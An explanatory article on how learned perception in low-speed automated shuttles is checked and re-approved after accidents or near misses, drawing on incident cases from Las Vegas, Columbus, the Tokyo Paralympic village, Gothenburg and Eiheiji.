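# Validating and certifying learned perception in automated shuttles after an accident or near miss

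## Automated shuttles, learned perception and safety approval

An automated shuttle is a small passenger vehicle, usually electric, that drives itself at low speed along a fixed route or inside a bounded area. Towns, campuses and airports use shuttles for short trips, often the last mile or so from a station or car park. Many recognise pedestrians, cyclists and cars with software that engineers trained on examples, whereas older software relied on hand-written rules. When a shuttle hits or nearly hits someone, the developer may retrain that software, and somebody then has to decide whether the changed vehicle may carry passengers again.

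METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023), an announcement from Japan's economy ministry, describes a small driverless service in the temple town of Eiheiji. Three seven-seat electric carts, with a fourth in reserve, run along about two kilometres of a disused railway line at 12 km/h or less, under remote monitoring. Other services keep an attendant on board. Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, began running two shuttles on a one-mile campus loop in 2018, at up to 12 mph (19 km/h). Each had a "safety conductor" who could take control and checked that riders wore seat belts.

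Shuttles are starting to run without attendants on board. In September 2026 Zurich Airport began running two shuttles from the Chinese company WeRide with no safety driver, while staff watch from a remote cockpit. Borrás (2026) reported in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* that the first trips carried no passengers, and the airport expected to let employees ride after about four weeks. Some shuttles also carry standing passengers, so how they brake matters a good deal.

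Fleets this small accumulate operating experience slowly. In its first year, the NAVI service in Jacksonville, Florida, drove just over 61,000 miles in autonomous mode and carried about 15,200 passengers, according to Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026).

### The conditions in which a shuttle may drive

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated limits. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic that the system was designed for and may drive in.

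The full ODD at Eiheiji limits the carts to one stretch of the old railway, where they follow an electromagnetic guide wire at no more than 12 km/h. The surface must not be frozen or otherwise unstable, and no emergency vehicle may be on the route. There must also be no heavy rain, snowfall, dense fog or darkness in which the carts could not detect the pedestrians around them. Because this last condition depends on what the carts can detect, a new detector that was worse at dusk would in effect shrink the ODD, even if its text stayed the same.

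*Support to Validation and Approval* (Douchain and Arbaretier, 2023), from the French research project PRISSMA on the safety of automated shuttles, distinguishes the ODD, the conditions the vehicle can handle, from the operational domain, the conditions it actually meets on its route. A change in the weather can take the shuttle outside its ODD within minutes. A person or a system must then notice and bring the shuttle to a safe fallback. Mcity's conductors judged this by the windscreen wipers and ended the service when the wipers had to run continuously.

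### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

The WATonoBus shuttle at the University of Waterloo in Canada is a useful example of how an automated shuttle handles an obstacle, because *WATonoBus* (Bhatt, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly every step. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the campus ring road ahead of the shuttle.

Six cameras, three lidars and two radars cover the scene. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. A radar measures distance and speed and works better in snow and fog. YOLOv4, a neural network, draws a box around each object it detects in the camera images and labels it with a class, such as "pedestrian". The Waterloo team retrained this network on data from its campus.

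Hand-written code processes the lidar points. One routine estimates the road surface and deletes its points, another filters out raindrops and snowflakes, and a third then clusters the remaining points by density. Each cluster has a position and a size but no class.

The software then fuses the sensor data. It matches lidar clusters with radar returns, projects them into the camera image and looks for a camera box in the same place. If it finds one, the pedestrian becomes a three-dimensional box with a position, size, velocity and class. If not, the cluster stays in the list as an "unknown object". The team shows this part of the system picking out geese near the kerb. The bus could therefore still stop for a pedestrian whom the neural network missed, provided the lidar returned enough points to form a cluster.

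Tracking links these detections over time. The *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source driving software, describes this step in more detail. Autoware's tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, drops stale tracks and starts new ones. It publishes the results ten times a second. If one detector briefly loses the pedestrian, the tracker keeps the track. A further step predicts where the pedestrian will go.

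Planning in WATonoBus is hand-written as well. It uses a finite state machine, which is a fixed list of situations (normal driving, intersection, pulling over and so on) with rules for moving between them, and the riskiest obstacle determines whether the bus goes or stops. The speed controller then works out the deceleration it needs:

a = v² / (2(Δs − Δs_min))

Here v is the current speed, Δs the distance to the obstacle along the path, and Δs_min the gap that the bus must keep. At its normal speed of 20 km/h and with an illustrative gap of two metres, the bus must brake at about 1.5 m/s² if the pedestrian enters this calculation at 12 metres, and at 3.1 m/s² if the pedestrian enters it at 7 metres. Late detection therefore causes hard braking even when the braking code works as intended.

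In this bus, camera recognition is learned and most of the rest is not. Other systems use learned components for different steps. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists neural networks for camera detection, lidar detection and labelling individual lidar points, alongside rule-based clustering. By default, a neural network and the clustering routine both search the lidar data. Separate options replace the rule-based removal of ground points and rule-based path prediction with neural networks. One therefore needs the configuration of a shuttle running Autoware to tell which steps are learned.

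The practical case for learned classification comes from the problems of earlier shuttles, which often had little ability to recognize objects. Bhatt and colleagues mention buses in Oslo that could not tell one kind of object from another, and a shuttle at Aalto University in Finland that made frequent emergency stops for snowflakes, heavy rain and flying leaves.

### Training, thresholds and two kinds of error

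A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Training starts from labelled examples, such as images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far its output is from the labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developer freezes the parameters and installs them in the vehicle. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and one can't simply be read off the parameters afterwards. Retraining repeats the process, usually with added examples, and can change every parameter.

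The network gives each candidate object a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the software discards any object that scores below a confidence threshold set by the developer. In Autoware 2.0.0, the basic lidar network has a threshold of 0.35 and one of the camera-only networks has a threshold of 0.2. A pedestrian with a score of 0.3 from that camera network is kept, but would be discarded if the threshold were 0.35. Autoware's designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

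A missed detection is a real object that the detector fails to report. A false detection is a report of an object that isn't there or isn't worth braking for. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so a detector that finds 950 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians has a recall of 95%. Raising the threshold removes false detections but can lower recall, and lowering the threshold does the reverse.

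Recall is a useful number, but it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. The tracker will probably bridge the gaps if the 50 missed pedestrians are isolated camera frames from 50 different crossings, but it will not if they are 50 consecutive frames of one child in a dark coat. Participants in a seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning researchers concluded more generally that safety is a property of the system, and that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. The seminar's report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (edited by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), lists the translation between component performance and vehicle safety as an unsolved problem.

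### How far ahead the shuttle must detect someone

Part of that translation is easy, because it is school physics. A shuttle moving at speed v covers v × t metres during the delay t between the obstacle becoming visible and the brakes taking hold. It then needs v² / (2a) metres to stop at a deceleration of a. The detection distance has to be at least the sum:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a shuttle at 12 km/h (3.33 m/s) travels 1.7 metres before it brakes and 2.8 metres while braking, about 4.4 metres in all. At 25 km/h (6.94 m/s), the top speed of the WEpod shuttles that once ran on a Dutch campus, the two parts are 3.5 and 12.1 metres, or about 15.5 metres. The speed has roughly doubled and the distance has grown three and a half times. Here are the same sums for other rates of braking, always with the half-second delay:

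| Speed | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 9.81 m/s² (1 g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 km/h | 7.2 m | 4.4 m | 3.5 m | 2.2 m |
| 20 km/h | 18.2 m | 10.5 m | 7.9 m | 4.4 m |
| 25 km/h | 27.6 m | 15.5 m | 11.5 m | 5.9 m |

These figures are minimums because they assume a level road with good grip, full braking from the first instant and no gap left between the shuttle and the pedestrian when it stops. If a retrained detector needed another half second to report the pedestrian reliably, a shuttle moving at 25 km/h would travel another 3.5 metres before braking.

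In the right-hand columns, hard braking looks like an easy remedy for late detection. The PRISSMA project's example requirements for a shuttle limited to 20 km/h allow normal braking of up to 3 m/s², but require braking at 1 g when the time to collision (the time until contact if nothing changes) falls to one second. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 5.6 metres in one second. According to the table, it can stop within that distance at 1 g but not at 3 m/s², so the rule makes sense for the person in the road.

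Passengers standing inside, however, may have to take a step to keep their balance even when a bus brakes normally. Krašna, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport*, reproduced bus braking on a moving platform with 24 healthy volunteers standing without handrails. The volunteers could keep their balance without taking a step at 1.0 m/s², but not at 2.5 m/s². The harder pulse also built up faster, so the size of the deceleration may not account for the whole difference. The results may also understate the difficulty for other passengers, because the volunteers were about 34 years old on average and anyone who had visibly struggled with the earlier tests was not given the hardest one. Krašna and colleagues also cite a proposed comfort limit of 1.0 to 1.5 m/s² for passengers without a handrail, and measurements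 of 1.2 to 3.0 m/s² in normal bus braking. The 2 m/s² in the example above is therefore ordinary for a bus but exceeds the proposed comfort limit. According to the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, older standing passengers run the highest risk of a fall when a vehicle brakes hard.

Passengers can be injured even when a shuttle is moving slowly. In February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop from 7.1 mph (11 km/h) and a passenger was injured. The company then suspended passenger service in the city (Muir, 2020, *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury*).

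Hard braking is not rare either. Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis, in *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, counted 4,820 decelerations of 3 m/s² or more over 1,796 site-days at ten European pilot sites. Each extra km/h of average speed was associated with a 34% higher rate. Rates ranged from about one event in 17 days at Linköping in Sweden to 15 a day at Klagenfurt in Austria. The counts do not separate braking for a real hazard from braking for something harmless, such as a leaf, so they cannot show how much hard braking better perception would prevent. They do suggest that a detector tuned to report everything would subject passengers to more hard braking.

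### Who checks, and who decides

Verification compares a system with its written requirements, while validation examines whether the system, including its requirements, is acceptably safe in real use. Engineers can verify the 1 g rule, for example, by putting a dummy in front of the shuttle on a test track and measuring the deceleration. The shuttle may pass and still throw a standing passenger to the floor, and only validation would reveal that the requirement was wrong for a vehicle with standing room. Douchain and Arbaretier argue more generally that success in verification carries over to validation only if the requirements were good.

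Certification is a formal statement, normally from an outside body, that a product or process meets a stated standard. Approval is an authority's permission to put the vehicle or the service on the road. The strength of the evidence behind either can vary greatly. The PRISSMA document distinguishes performance that the manufacturer merely declares, performance backed by evidence, performance that a third party certifies, and performance that a public authority tests itself.

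At least four parties have a role in safety approval. The developer builds the ADS and holds the training data. The operator runs the service. An independent assessor examines the evidence, and the authority grants or refuses permission. In Singapore's Punggol district, for example, the transport company ComfortDelGro runs a shuttle service using Pony.ai's technology, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous shuttle trial service launched in Singapore* (2026). At Eiheiji, a consortium around a national research institute handled the technology, and a local company applied to run the service. The prefecture's Public Safety Commission approved the operation in May 2023, six weeks after a separate approval of the driving system.

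The assessor's role is the easiest to confuse with the others. Mcity tested its shuttles, built by the French company Navya, on a closed track with cyclists, crossing cars and pedestrians approaching from either side. It reported the results to a university committee, then tested the shuttles on the real route for several weeks before any riders boarded. As an assessor, Mcity was independent of Navya but hardly independent of the project, which was its own.

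In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft rules required manufacturers to do this through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for a defined operational design domain (ODD).

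Any such demonstration applies to the system as it was tested. Retraining leaves the vehicle, the route and the wording of the ODD unchanged, but it replaces the parameters that determine whether the shuttle detects a pedestrian at 15 metres or at 7. What would justify saying that the retrained model is safe for its ODD?

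## Which accidents and near misses call for re-examination

Many collisions give no reason to retrain anything. In March 2021, a driver in Barkarby, near Stockholm, ran into a self-driving bus parked at a stop and damaged its paint. The driver admitted not watching behind, according to The Machine Record's *A driver who was not watching behind*, an entry in a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. A better detector could not have prevented the collision, because the bus was parked.

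Authorities and companies use several overlapping terms for accidents and near misses, and they don't all define them the same way. An accident injures someone or damages something. An incident is any departure from normal operation that matters for safety, whether or not it causes harm. A near miss is an incident in which only a small margin or luck prevented a collision or an injury. A hazardous event is dangerous behaviour by the vehicle in a situation where it could hurt someone. For example, if a shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian on the crossing ahead, that is a hazardous event even if the shuttle doesn't hit them. Failing to detect a pedestrian in a garden beside the road is also an error, but it endangers no one.

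A component needs re-examination if an accident or near miss contradicted something the approval assumed, such as the distance at which the shuttle detects pedestrians or the attendant's ability to take over in time. Whether anyone was hurt and who was at fault matter for compensation and for the police, but they don't determine whether re-examination is needed. An unacceptable event is an accident or near miss serious or surprising enough to put the existing approval in question.

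An approval can need re-examination even when nobody has been hurt and nobody is to blame. A self-driving bus line in Trelleborg, southern Sweden, did not run from November 2022 to April 2023. According to The Machine Record's *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months*, one reason was that the bus had trouble determining its own position, which made it unsafe in traffic. Charging problems and the manufacturer's financial troubles also contributed. A shuttle that follows a mapped path has to know where it is, so the positioning problem seriously contradicted the basis for approval even without an accident.

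Settling who was at fault can also leave open whether the shuttle is safe. In June 2021, a pickup reversed out of a parking space into a shuttle driving itself at about 16 km/h in Gothenburg. The pickup driver accepted responsibility. However, the safety driver had stopped the shuttle manually, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*. The pickup driver's admission therefore doesn't settle whether the shuttle would have braked by itself.

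### How operators find near misses

Near misses cause no damage, so someone has to look for them. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) proposed a scheme to the British transport ministry for monitoring low-speed shuttles. It combines lagging measures, which count harm that has already happened, with leading measures, which detect warning signs.

Hard braking is the easiest warning sign to record. The shuttle that a truck hit in Las Vegas in 2017 carried a commercial driving recorder that saved video whenever the vehicle lost 9 mph of speed within one second, or about 4 m/s². The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* found that the recorder saved video of the collision only because the attendant slapped the window to get the truck driver's attention. The shuttle had slowed down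 over about 27 metres, which takes only about 0.9 m/s² even from its permitted top speed of 25 km/h, well below the recorder's threshold.

Interventions by the person on board are another source. Japan's committee for investigating automated-vehicle accidents, 自動運転車事故調査委員会, counted them in *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), its report on an accident in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. Operators of the village's automated buses pressed the emergency stop 42 times in the 36 days the village was open for the Olympics, and three more times in the first 12 days of the Paralympic period, the last time in the accident itself. The rate fell from more than one a day to one every four days. Without the reason for each press, one cannot tell whether the buses were driving better, the traffic had changed, or the operators had become more tolerant.

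Remote supervisors can report near misses too. Navya, which built the Las Vegas shuttle, ran a 24-hour control centre in Lyon where employees could watch the shuttle's data and camera video. Attendants could reach them by intercom. As shuttles start to run without attendants, remote supervisors will have to report much of what attendants notice now.

Time to collision, which triggers the 1 g braking in the PRISSMA requirements, can also show afterwards how close two road users came to hitting each other:

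time to collision = gap / closing speed

The collision between a tram and an automated bus in Gothenburg in May 2026 shows how quickly this number can change. The Machine Record gives figures from the bus operator's internal investigation. The bus braked from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds, with a tram about 12 metres behind it at 28 km/h. Before the bus braked, the tram was gaining on it by only 1 km/h, or 0.28 m/s, so the time to collision was 12 / 0.28, or about 43 seconds. Here is what happens next if the bus slows evenly and the tram keeps its speed:

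| Time since the bus began braking | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 12.0 m | 0.3 m/s | 43 s |
| 0.5 s | 11.5 m | 1.6 m/s | 7.2 s |
| 1.0 s | 10.4 m | 2.9 m/s | 3.6 s |
| 1.5 s | 8.6 m | 4.2 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 6.2 m | 5.6 m/s | 1.1 s |

The real figures were probably a little better, because the tram had slowed to about 22 km/h when it hit the bus. Still, the time to collision fell from a seemingly very safe 43 seconds to almost zero in two seconds. The measure does not account for the possibility that the vehicle in front will brake. The following time, which is the gap divided by the speed of the vehicle behind, is therefore worth recording too. For the tram it was only about 1.5 seconds.

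### Why a missed object may leave no trace

A shuttle can calculate a time to collision only for an object it has detected. If its neural network and its lidar clustering both miss a pedestrian, the planning software has nothing to brake for, and the shuttle drives on at a steady speed. If the pedestrian jumps back in time, the log looks the same as it would for an empty road. Lowering the time-to-collision threshold for a near miss would not flag this event, because the shuttle never calculated a time to collision for that pedestrian.

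A monitoring scheme that relies on the vehicle to flag its own near misses records every false alarm that causes hard braking, but the worst perception failures are among the events it is least likely to record. Perren and colleagues therefore add other ways of detecting events, beyond what the vehicle captures by itself.

The raw camera and lidar recordings would normally show the pedestrian, if the operator keeps them and someone knows where to look. A report from an attendant, a passenger or the pedestrian can supply the time and place. Engineers can also run a different detector over the recordings and look for objects that the shuttle's software did not report, although two detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same person. Storage limits how long these checks are possible. The Las Vegas shuttle had room for at least 12 hours of complete data, so a complaint that arrived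 two days later might have come too late.

### Las Vegas and Columbus

The Las Vegas collision happened on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day with passengers. A delivery truck was backing into an alley ahead of it. According to Navya's incident report, which the investigators checked against video, the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. It began to slow at 30 metres because Navya had programmed it to stop three metres from any obstacle. The attendant pressed the emergency stop when the shuttle was almost stationary. The truck kept coming while the attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and 11 seconds later its front tyre hit the shuttle. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

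The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It said the attendant's inability to take manual control contributed. The handheld controller, which also operated the horn, was in a closed compartment. Keolis, the operating company, later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it within reach.

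The accident gives no reason to doubt the shuttle's perception, which detected the truck in good time. But it did contradict what Keolis told federal regulators when it applied for approval to import the shuttle, which was that a trained person would always be in a position to take control. The attendant told investigators that he had considered moving the shuttle manually but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The attendant's role therefore needed re-examination, and perhaps so did the assumption that a shuttle is safe once it has stopped.

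In the Columbus accident of February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle's sudden stop caused a passenger to fall from her seat. As the shuttle was pulling away from a stop, the software detected a slight deviation from the expected steering. This triggered the "safety chain", a set of conditions that must all be met or the vehicle stops. EasyMile worked this out from logs and video, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NHTSA OKs EasyMile’s Resumption of U.S. Passenger Operations*. The explanation comes from the company and the city's project staff, and no independent investigator seems to have tested it.

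The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, paused EasyMile's shuttles and then agreed to let them resume under a safety plan. The company had to install seat belts, add signs and announcements telling passengers to hold on, and train its operators more rigorously. It was also working on a software update to make the safety chain less strict.

No object was involved, so retraining a detector would not have helped. The event contradicted the assumption that stopping is a safe response to an anomaly. Seat belts make sudden stops less harmful. The looser rules make them rarer, but a real steering fault might have to become larger before the shuttle stops. That trade-off deserves its own re-examination, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports only that the new rules would still fall within safety parameters.

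### The Paralympic village

The bus in the Tokyo village was a Toyota with a touchscreen and an emergency button instead of ordinary driving controls. It steered itself and controlled its own speed, but the operator on board was still responsible for watching the surroundings. The Japanese committee therefore classed it as Level 2, or driver assistance. Toyota had earlier presented it as equivalent to Level 4, at which the system does all the driving within its limits, and the committee thought this might have misled some of the people involved.

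On 26 August 2021, the bus was turning right at a junction without traffic lights. Its sensors detected someone near the pedestrian crossing, either a pedestrian or the traffic guard, and it slowed down. Just before it stopped, the operator pressed "GO". This removed the pavement beside the crossing from the area in which the bus brakes for objects. The designers had set it up this way so that a guard standing on the pavement could not hold up the bus indefinitely.

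A visually impaired athlete was walking along that pavement and turned towards the crossing about four seconds before the bus stopped. The operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" 2.2 seconds before the stop, when the bus was moving at about 6 km/h. The bus began normal braking when its sensors detected the athlete within 50 cm of its side, and emergency braking at 30 cm. This was too late to prevent a collision. At the athlete's walking speed of about 1.2 m/s, covering 50 cm straight towards the bus takes roughly 0.4 seconds, and the bus needed another 1.3 seconds to stop. The athlete struck the side of the bus, fell and suffered a minor leg injury.

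The Japanese committee found several causes. It estimated that the operator had reacted about a second too late. The guard was holding back pedestrians to let the bus through, as his employer had taught its staff to do. The employer had read "bus priority" in the organisers' manual, whereas the organisers and Toyota understood that pedestrians had priority over buses. Toyota had asked for traffic lights but did not get them, and it thought the junction needed six guards, but there were only two.

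The buses resumed service on 31 August. The US Department of Transportation's *Add Auditory-Warning Systems to AV Shuttles to Ensure Pedestrian Safety* (2023), which summarises press reports, lists the changes: louder warning sounds, a second safety operator on each bus, and 20 guides at busy crossings instead of six.

A better detector would not have made the bus brake earlier, because the software ignored anything the sensors picked up on the pavement. Better prediction might have helped, but the committee noted that no standard technology could fully predict whether a pedestrian would step onto a crossing, and considered it reasonable to leave that judgement to the operator. If a developer later gives that judgement to a learned component and removes the operator, a similar accident would contradict the approval much more directly.

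It will remain unknown how well the sensors tracked the athlete along the pavement, because the emergency stop button cut all power on the bus before it could save the detailed detection data to permanent storage. The investigators had to rely on video and basic vehicle data such as speed and braking. Operators used this button in the most dangerous moments, so the design put the most useful recordings at risk.

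### Gothenburg

The Gothenburg bus, a Karsan e-ATAK with driving software from Adastec, was larger than most shuttles. On 25 May 2026, about an hour after its first trip with passengers, an amphibious tour bus came towards it, and the safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard, and the tram behind hit the e-ATAK. Nobody was seriously hurt, although some passengers went to emergency care to be checked.

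Karsan said that the driving system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. An investigation by the operator, Vy, also found that the tram had probably kept too little distance, but that the hard braking might have disrupted traffic.

The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, nevertheless revoked the permit, as Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. The accident was only part of the reason, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). The agency had also identified problems with the bus's behaviour in certain traffic situations and with the safety driver's ability to intervene. The project had made several changes, but the accident showed that the risks remained.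 Vy's risk assessment had covered this kind of situation, with the safety driver taking control as one of the main safeguards, but the driver did not take control that day.

Even if Karsan is right about the tram, the agency may have been right to revoke the permit. City traffic includes vehicles that follow too closely, and a bus that brakes hard for an oncoming vehicle in its own lane has to cope with them. If the software functioned as designed, the design needs re-examination. Safety engineers call a circumstance like the closely passing tour bus a triggering condition because it can make a system behave dangerously even when nothing in it is broken.

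This case gives the most reason of the four to re-examine learned perception, though the published findings don't establish whether perception was at fault. The tour bus was real, so this was not a simple false detection. The software may have placed the bus closer than it was, or predicted that it would cross the line. Alternatively, the perception may have been accurate and the planning rules too cautious. Retraining could help with an error in a learned detector or predictor, but not with an overcautious rule.

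Vy had faced a similar uncertainty after an earlier incident on the same line in October 2025. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* lists questions that Vy put to Adastec, including how the problem could be isolated to obstacle avoidance alone and whether the bus would be safe with a new lidar mount. The column for Adastec's answers is empty in the released copy.

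Västtrafik, the region's public transport company, later ended this part of the trial. Its project leader said that traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for today's technology, according to Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reports that Norway's road authority has cleared the same type of bus to run in Stavanger without a safety driver, after a little over three years on the same route. The two decisions are compatible because each concerns a bus on a particular route, but it would be sensible to check whether the Stavanger bus could brake in the same way with traffic close behind it.

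None of these investigations established that a learned detector had missed a person. The October 2023 shuttle accident in Eiheiji, in which a cart hit a bicycle, raises this question more directly.

### How low to set the threshold

There is a good case for a low threshold, because small fleets have few serious accidents and an authority that waits for one may wait for years while warning signs accumulate. Thresholds borrowed from ordinary vehicles can also be far too high for shuttles. The recorder in Las Vegas had a threshold of a 9 mph loss of speed in one second. The Columbus shuttle was travelling at 7.1 mph and the Tokyo bus at about 4 mph, so neither could have lost that much speed, yet in each case someone was injured. The Gothenburg bus braked at 2.6 m/s² on average. Unless its peak reached 3 m/s², this would not have counted as hard braking in the European survey by Sekadakis and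 colleagues.

The argument against a low threshold is that it produces many events. The Klagenfurt shuttle had about 15 hard decelerations a day, so it would rarely have run if each one had led to a suspension.

People may also stop reporting if every report causes a lot of disruption. After an emergency stop in the Paralympic village, the control room told every bus in service to halt at the nearest stop, and specialists had to come and restart the affected bus. An operator who knows this has a reason to try something milder first. In the accident, the operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" first and used the emergency stop only after the bus had come to rest. The disruption may have influenced that choice, but the committee could not interview the operator and did not suggest this explanation. Still, I think any reporting scheme should be checked for this problem, because a fall in reports caused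 by reluctance looks just like an improvement in safety.

Much of this disagreement disappears if recording an event and suspending a service have different thresholds. Perren and colleagues propose that companies immediately report any collision with injuries and any event which shows that the safety case no longer holds. Other events would go into periodic reports, which the regulator would check for trends. Suppose a shuttle's safety case is based on an average of one hard-braking event every ten days, and the shuttle has five in ten days. If that average is right and the events are independent, five or more would occur in only about 0.4% of ten-day periods, so the five events together are strong evidence against the safety case even if none was alarming by itself.

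The weak point of this proposal is that the manufacturer investigates and classifies each event first. In Gothenburg, the manufacturer's preliminary view was that the driving system had nothing to do with the accident. NHTSA's conditions for the Las Vegas shuttle had a similar weakness. Keolis had to report crashes and near misses within 24 hours, and also "difficult edge cases that the system could not handle without further modification". The edge-case criterion is close to the right one, but a company may need weeks of analysis to find out whether a modification is necessary.

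It helps if the approval states its assumptions precisely enough for an event to contradict them. If an approval assumes only that the shuttle detects pedestrians "reliably", the manufacturer can describe almost any single miss as an exception. One well-documented miss is enough to justify re-examination when the approval assumes that the shuttle reports every pedestrian in its path before coming within 15 metres of them.

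## Finding out whether the learned component was the cause

On 29 October 2023, a driverless cart in Eiheiji hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. The cart sensed the contact and made an emergency stop, and none of its four passengers was hurt. According to The Japan Times, the town reported that the camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although another sensor had detected it.

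This is the clearest documented shuttle accident in which a learned component failed, but the failure doesn't fully explain the collision. One sensor had detected the bicycle, and that could have been enough to stop the cart. Perhaps the software ignored this sensor, reacted too late or placed the bicycle outside the cart's path. Retraining the camera's neural network could solve only some of these problems.

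### How the Eiheiji cart combined its sensors

The consortium that built the carts described them in a report for Japan's economy ministry, *無人自動運転等の CASE 対応に向けた実証・支援事業* (経済産業省, 2023). The report dates from June 2023, four months before the accident, so it doesn't cover what happened that day, and the software may have changed in the meantime, but it does narrow down the possibilities.

A camera behind the windscreen took ten images a second. A neural network drew boxes around people, cars and bicycles between 3.5 and 25 metres away. The cart also had a radar, and ultrasonic sensors covered the last five metres. The software compared camera boxes with radar objects by their overlap in the image, their distance and their shape. If a radar object matched a camera box, the software gave it the box's class, such as "bicycle". Otherwise the object stayed listed as "unknown".

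The cart could stop for an obstacle in two ways. When there was an obstacle ahead, ordinary speed control stopped the cart if the obstacle was in its path and slowed it to a crawl if the obstacle was beside the path. Emergency braking was for imminent collisions. The emergency brake that used camera and radar had conditions for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, but the consortium lists none for unknown objects. If the software worked as described, a bicycle that only the radar detected could slow the cart but could not trigger this brake.

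A separate emergency brake used the ultrasonic sensors and did not need to classify the object. In tests with a standing dummy, it stopped the cart in time at 3 km/h, but at 5 and 6 km/h the cart hit the dummy before stopping. The accident speed was between 3 and 5 km/h. The developers also found that small surfaces, which would include a pedal, were harder to detect.

Another possible explanation hardly involves the camera. The cart is 1.3 metres wide, so its sides are 0.65 metres from its centre line. In the tests with stationary objects, it stopped for a dummy 0.7 metres from the centre line, and it slowed down and passed a pedestrian at 1.2 metres. The developers list no test with an object between those two distances. A parked bicycle's frame could be outside the cart's path while its pedal sticks into the path. In that case the cart might have passed slowly and hit the pedal even if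 the camera had recognised the bicycle correctly. A speed of 4 km/h would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a cart approaching or leaving a stop.

The tests before approval included a bicycle riding towards the cart and another cutting in from behind, but no parked bicycle.

The service resumed in March 2024 after measures to improve visual recognition, according to Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024). There seems to be no public account of what these measures were. The developers may, for example, have retrained the network, lowered its confidence threshold or changed the treatment of unknown objects. It also isn't public which sensor detected the bicycle, exactly where the bicycle stood, or what tests the carts passed before carrying passengers again. The town's own report seems to be known only through press coverage.

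The developers had time for a thorough investigation because the carts never run between December and February, as the town explained in a presentation that November (永平寺町, 2023). The service therefore lost little more than a month of weekends and holidays to the accident.

### Preserving the evidence and replaying it

An investigation should begin by saving the logs and the exact software version. A release number isn't enough to identify that version, so engineers also need the network's parameters, the thresholds, the sensor calibration, the map and the tracker settings. They can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. If the developer installs an update before these copies are made, the model that missed the bicycle may be lost, and investigators may end up examining a different system from the one that crashed.

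The Eiheiji carts had two recorders. One stored the data required by vehicle regulations for six months. The consortium added the other specifically for analysing accidents, and it recorded more detailed sensor outputs and changes in the system's state. Such a recorder must also keep power during an emergency stop, which the one on the Paralympic village bus did not.

The next step is to put all the recordings on one clock. In 0.1 seconds, a cart at 4 km/h moves 11 cm and a shuttle at 25 km/h moves 69 cm. At the higher speed, a clock error of a few tenths of a second could make a late detection look like an early one.

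A timeline shows where the information was lost. If the bicycle is visible in the images but missing from the camera's list of objects, the network failed to detect it or the threshold filtered it out. If it is in the camera's list but not in the merged list, it was lost during fusion. The timeline also shows how long the failure lasted. A cart approaching in a straight line at 12 km/h takes about 6.5 seconds to get from 25 to 3.5 metres away, and the camera takes about 64 images in that time. If the Eiheiji network missed an unobstructed bicycle throughout such an approach, it failed dozens of times in a row. After that, the bicycle would have been too close for the camera, and the software would have depended on the other sensors and on earlier detections.

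The timeline can't explain why the network missed the bicycle, so engineers replay the recorded images through the preserved model and first check whether the outputs match the log. If they match, the images and the model are enough to produce the miss, and there is no need to suppose a loose cable or an overloaded computer. If they differ, the engineers may have the wrong version of the model or incomplete recordings, or the vehicle's hardware may have malfunctioned.

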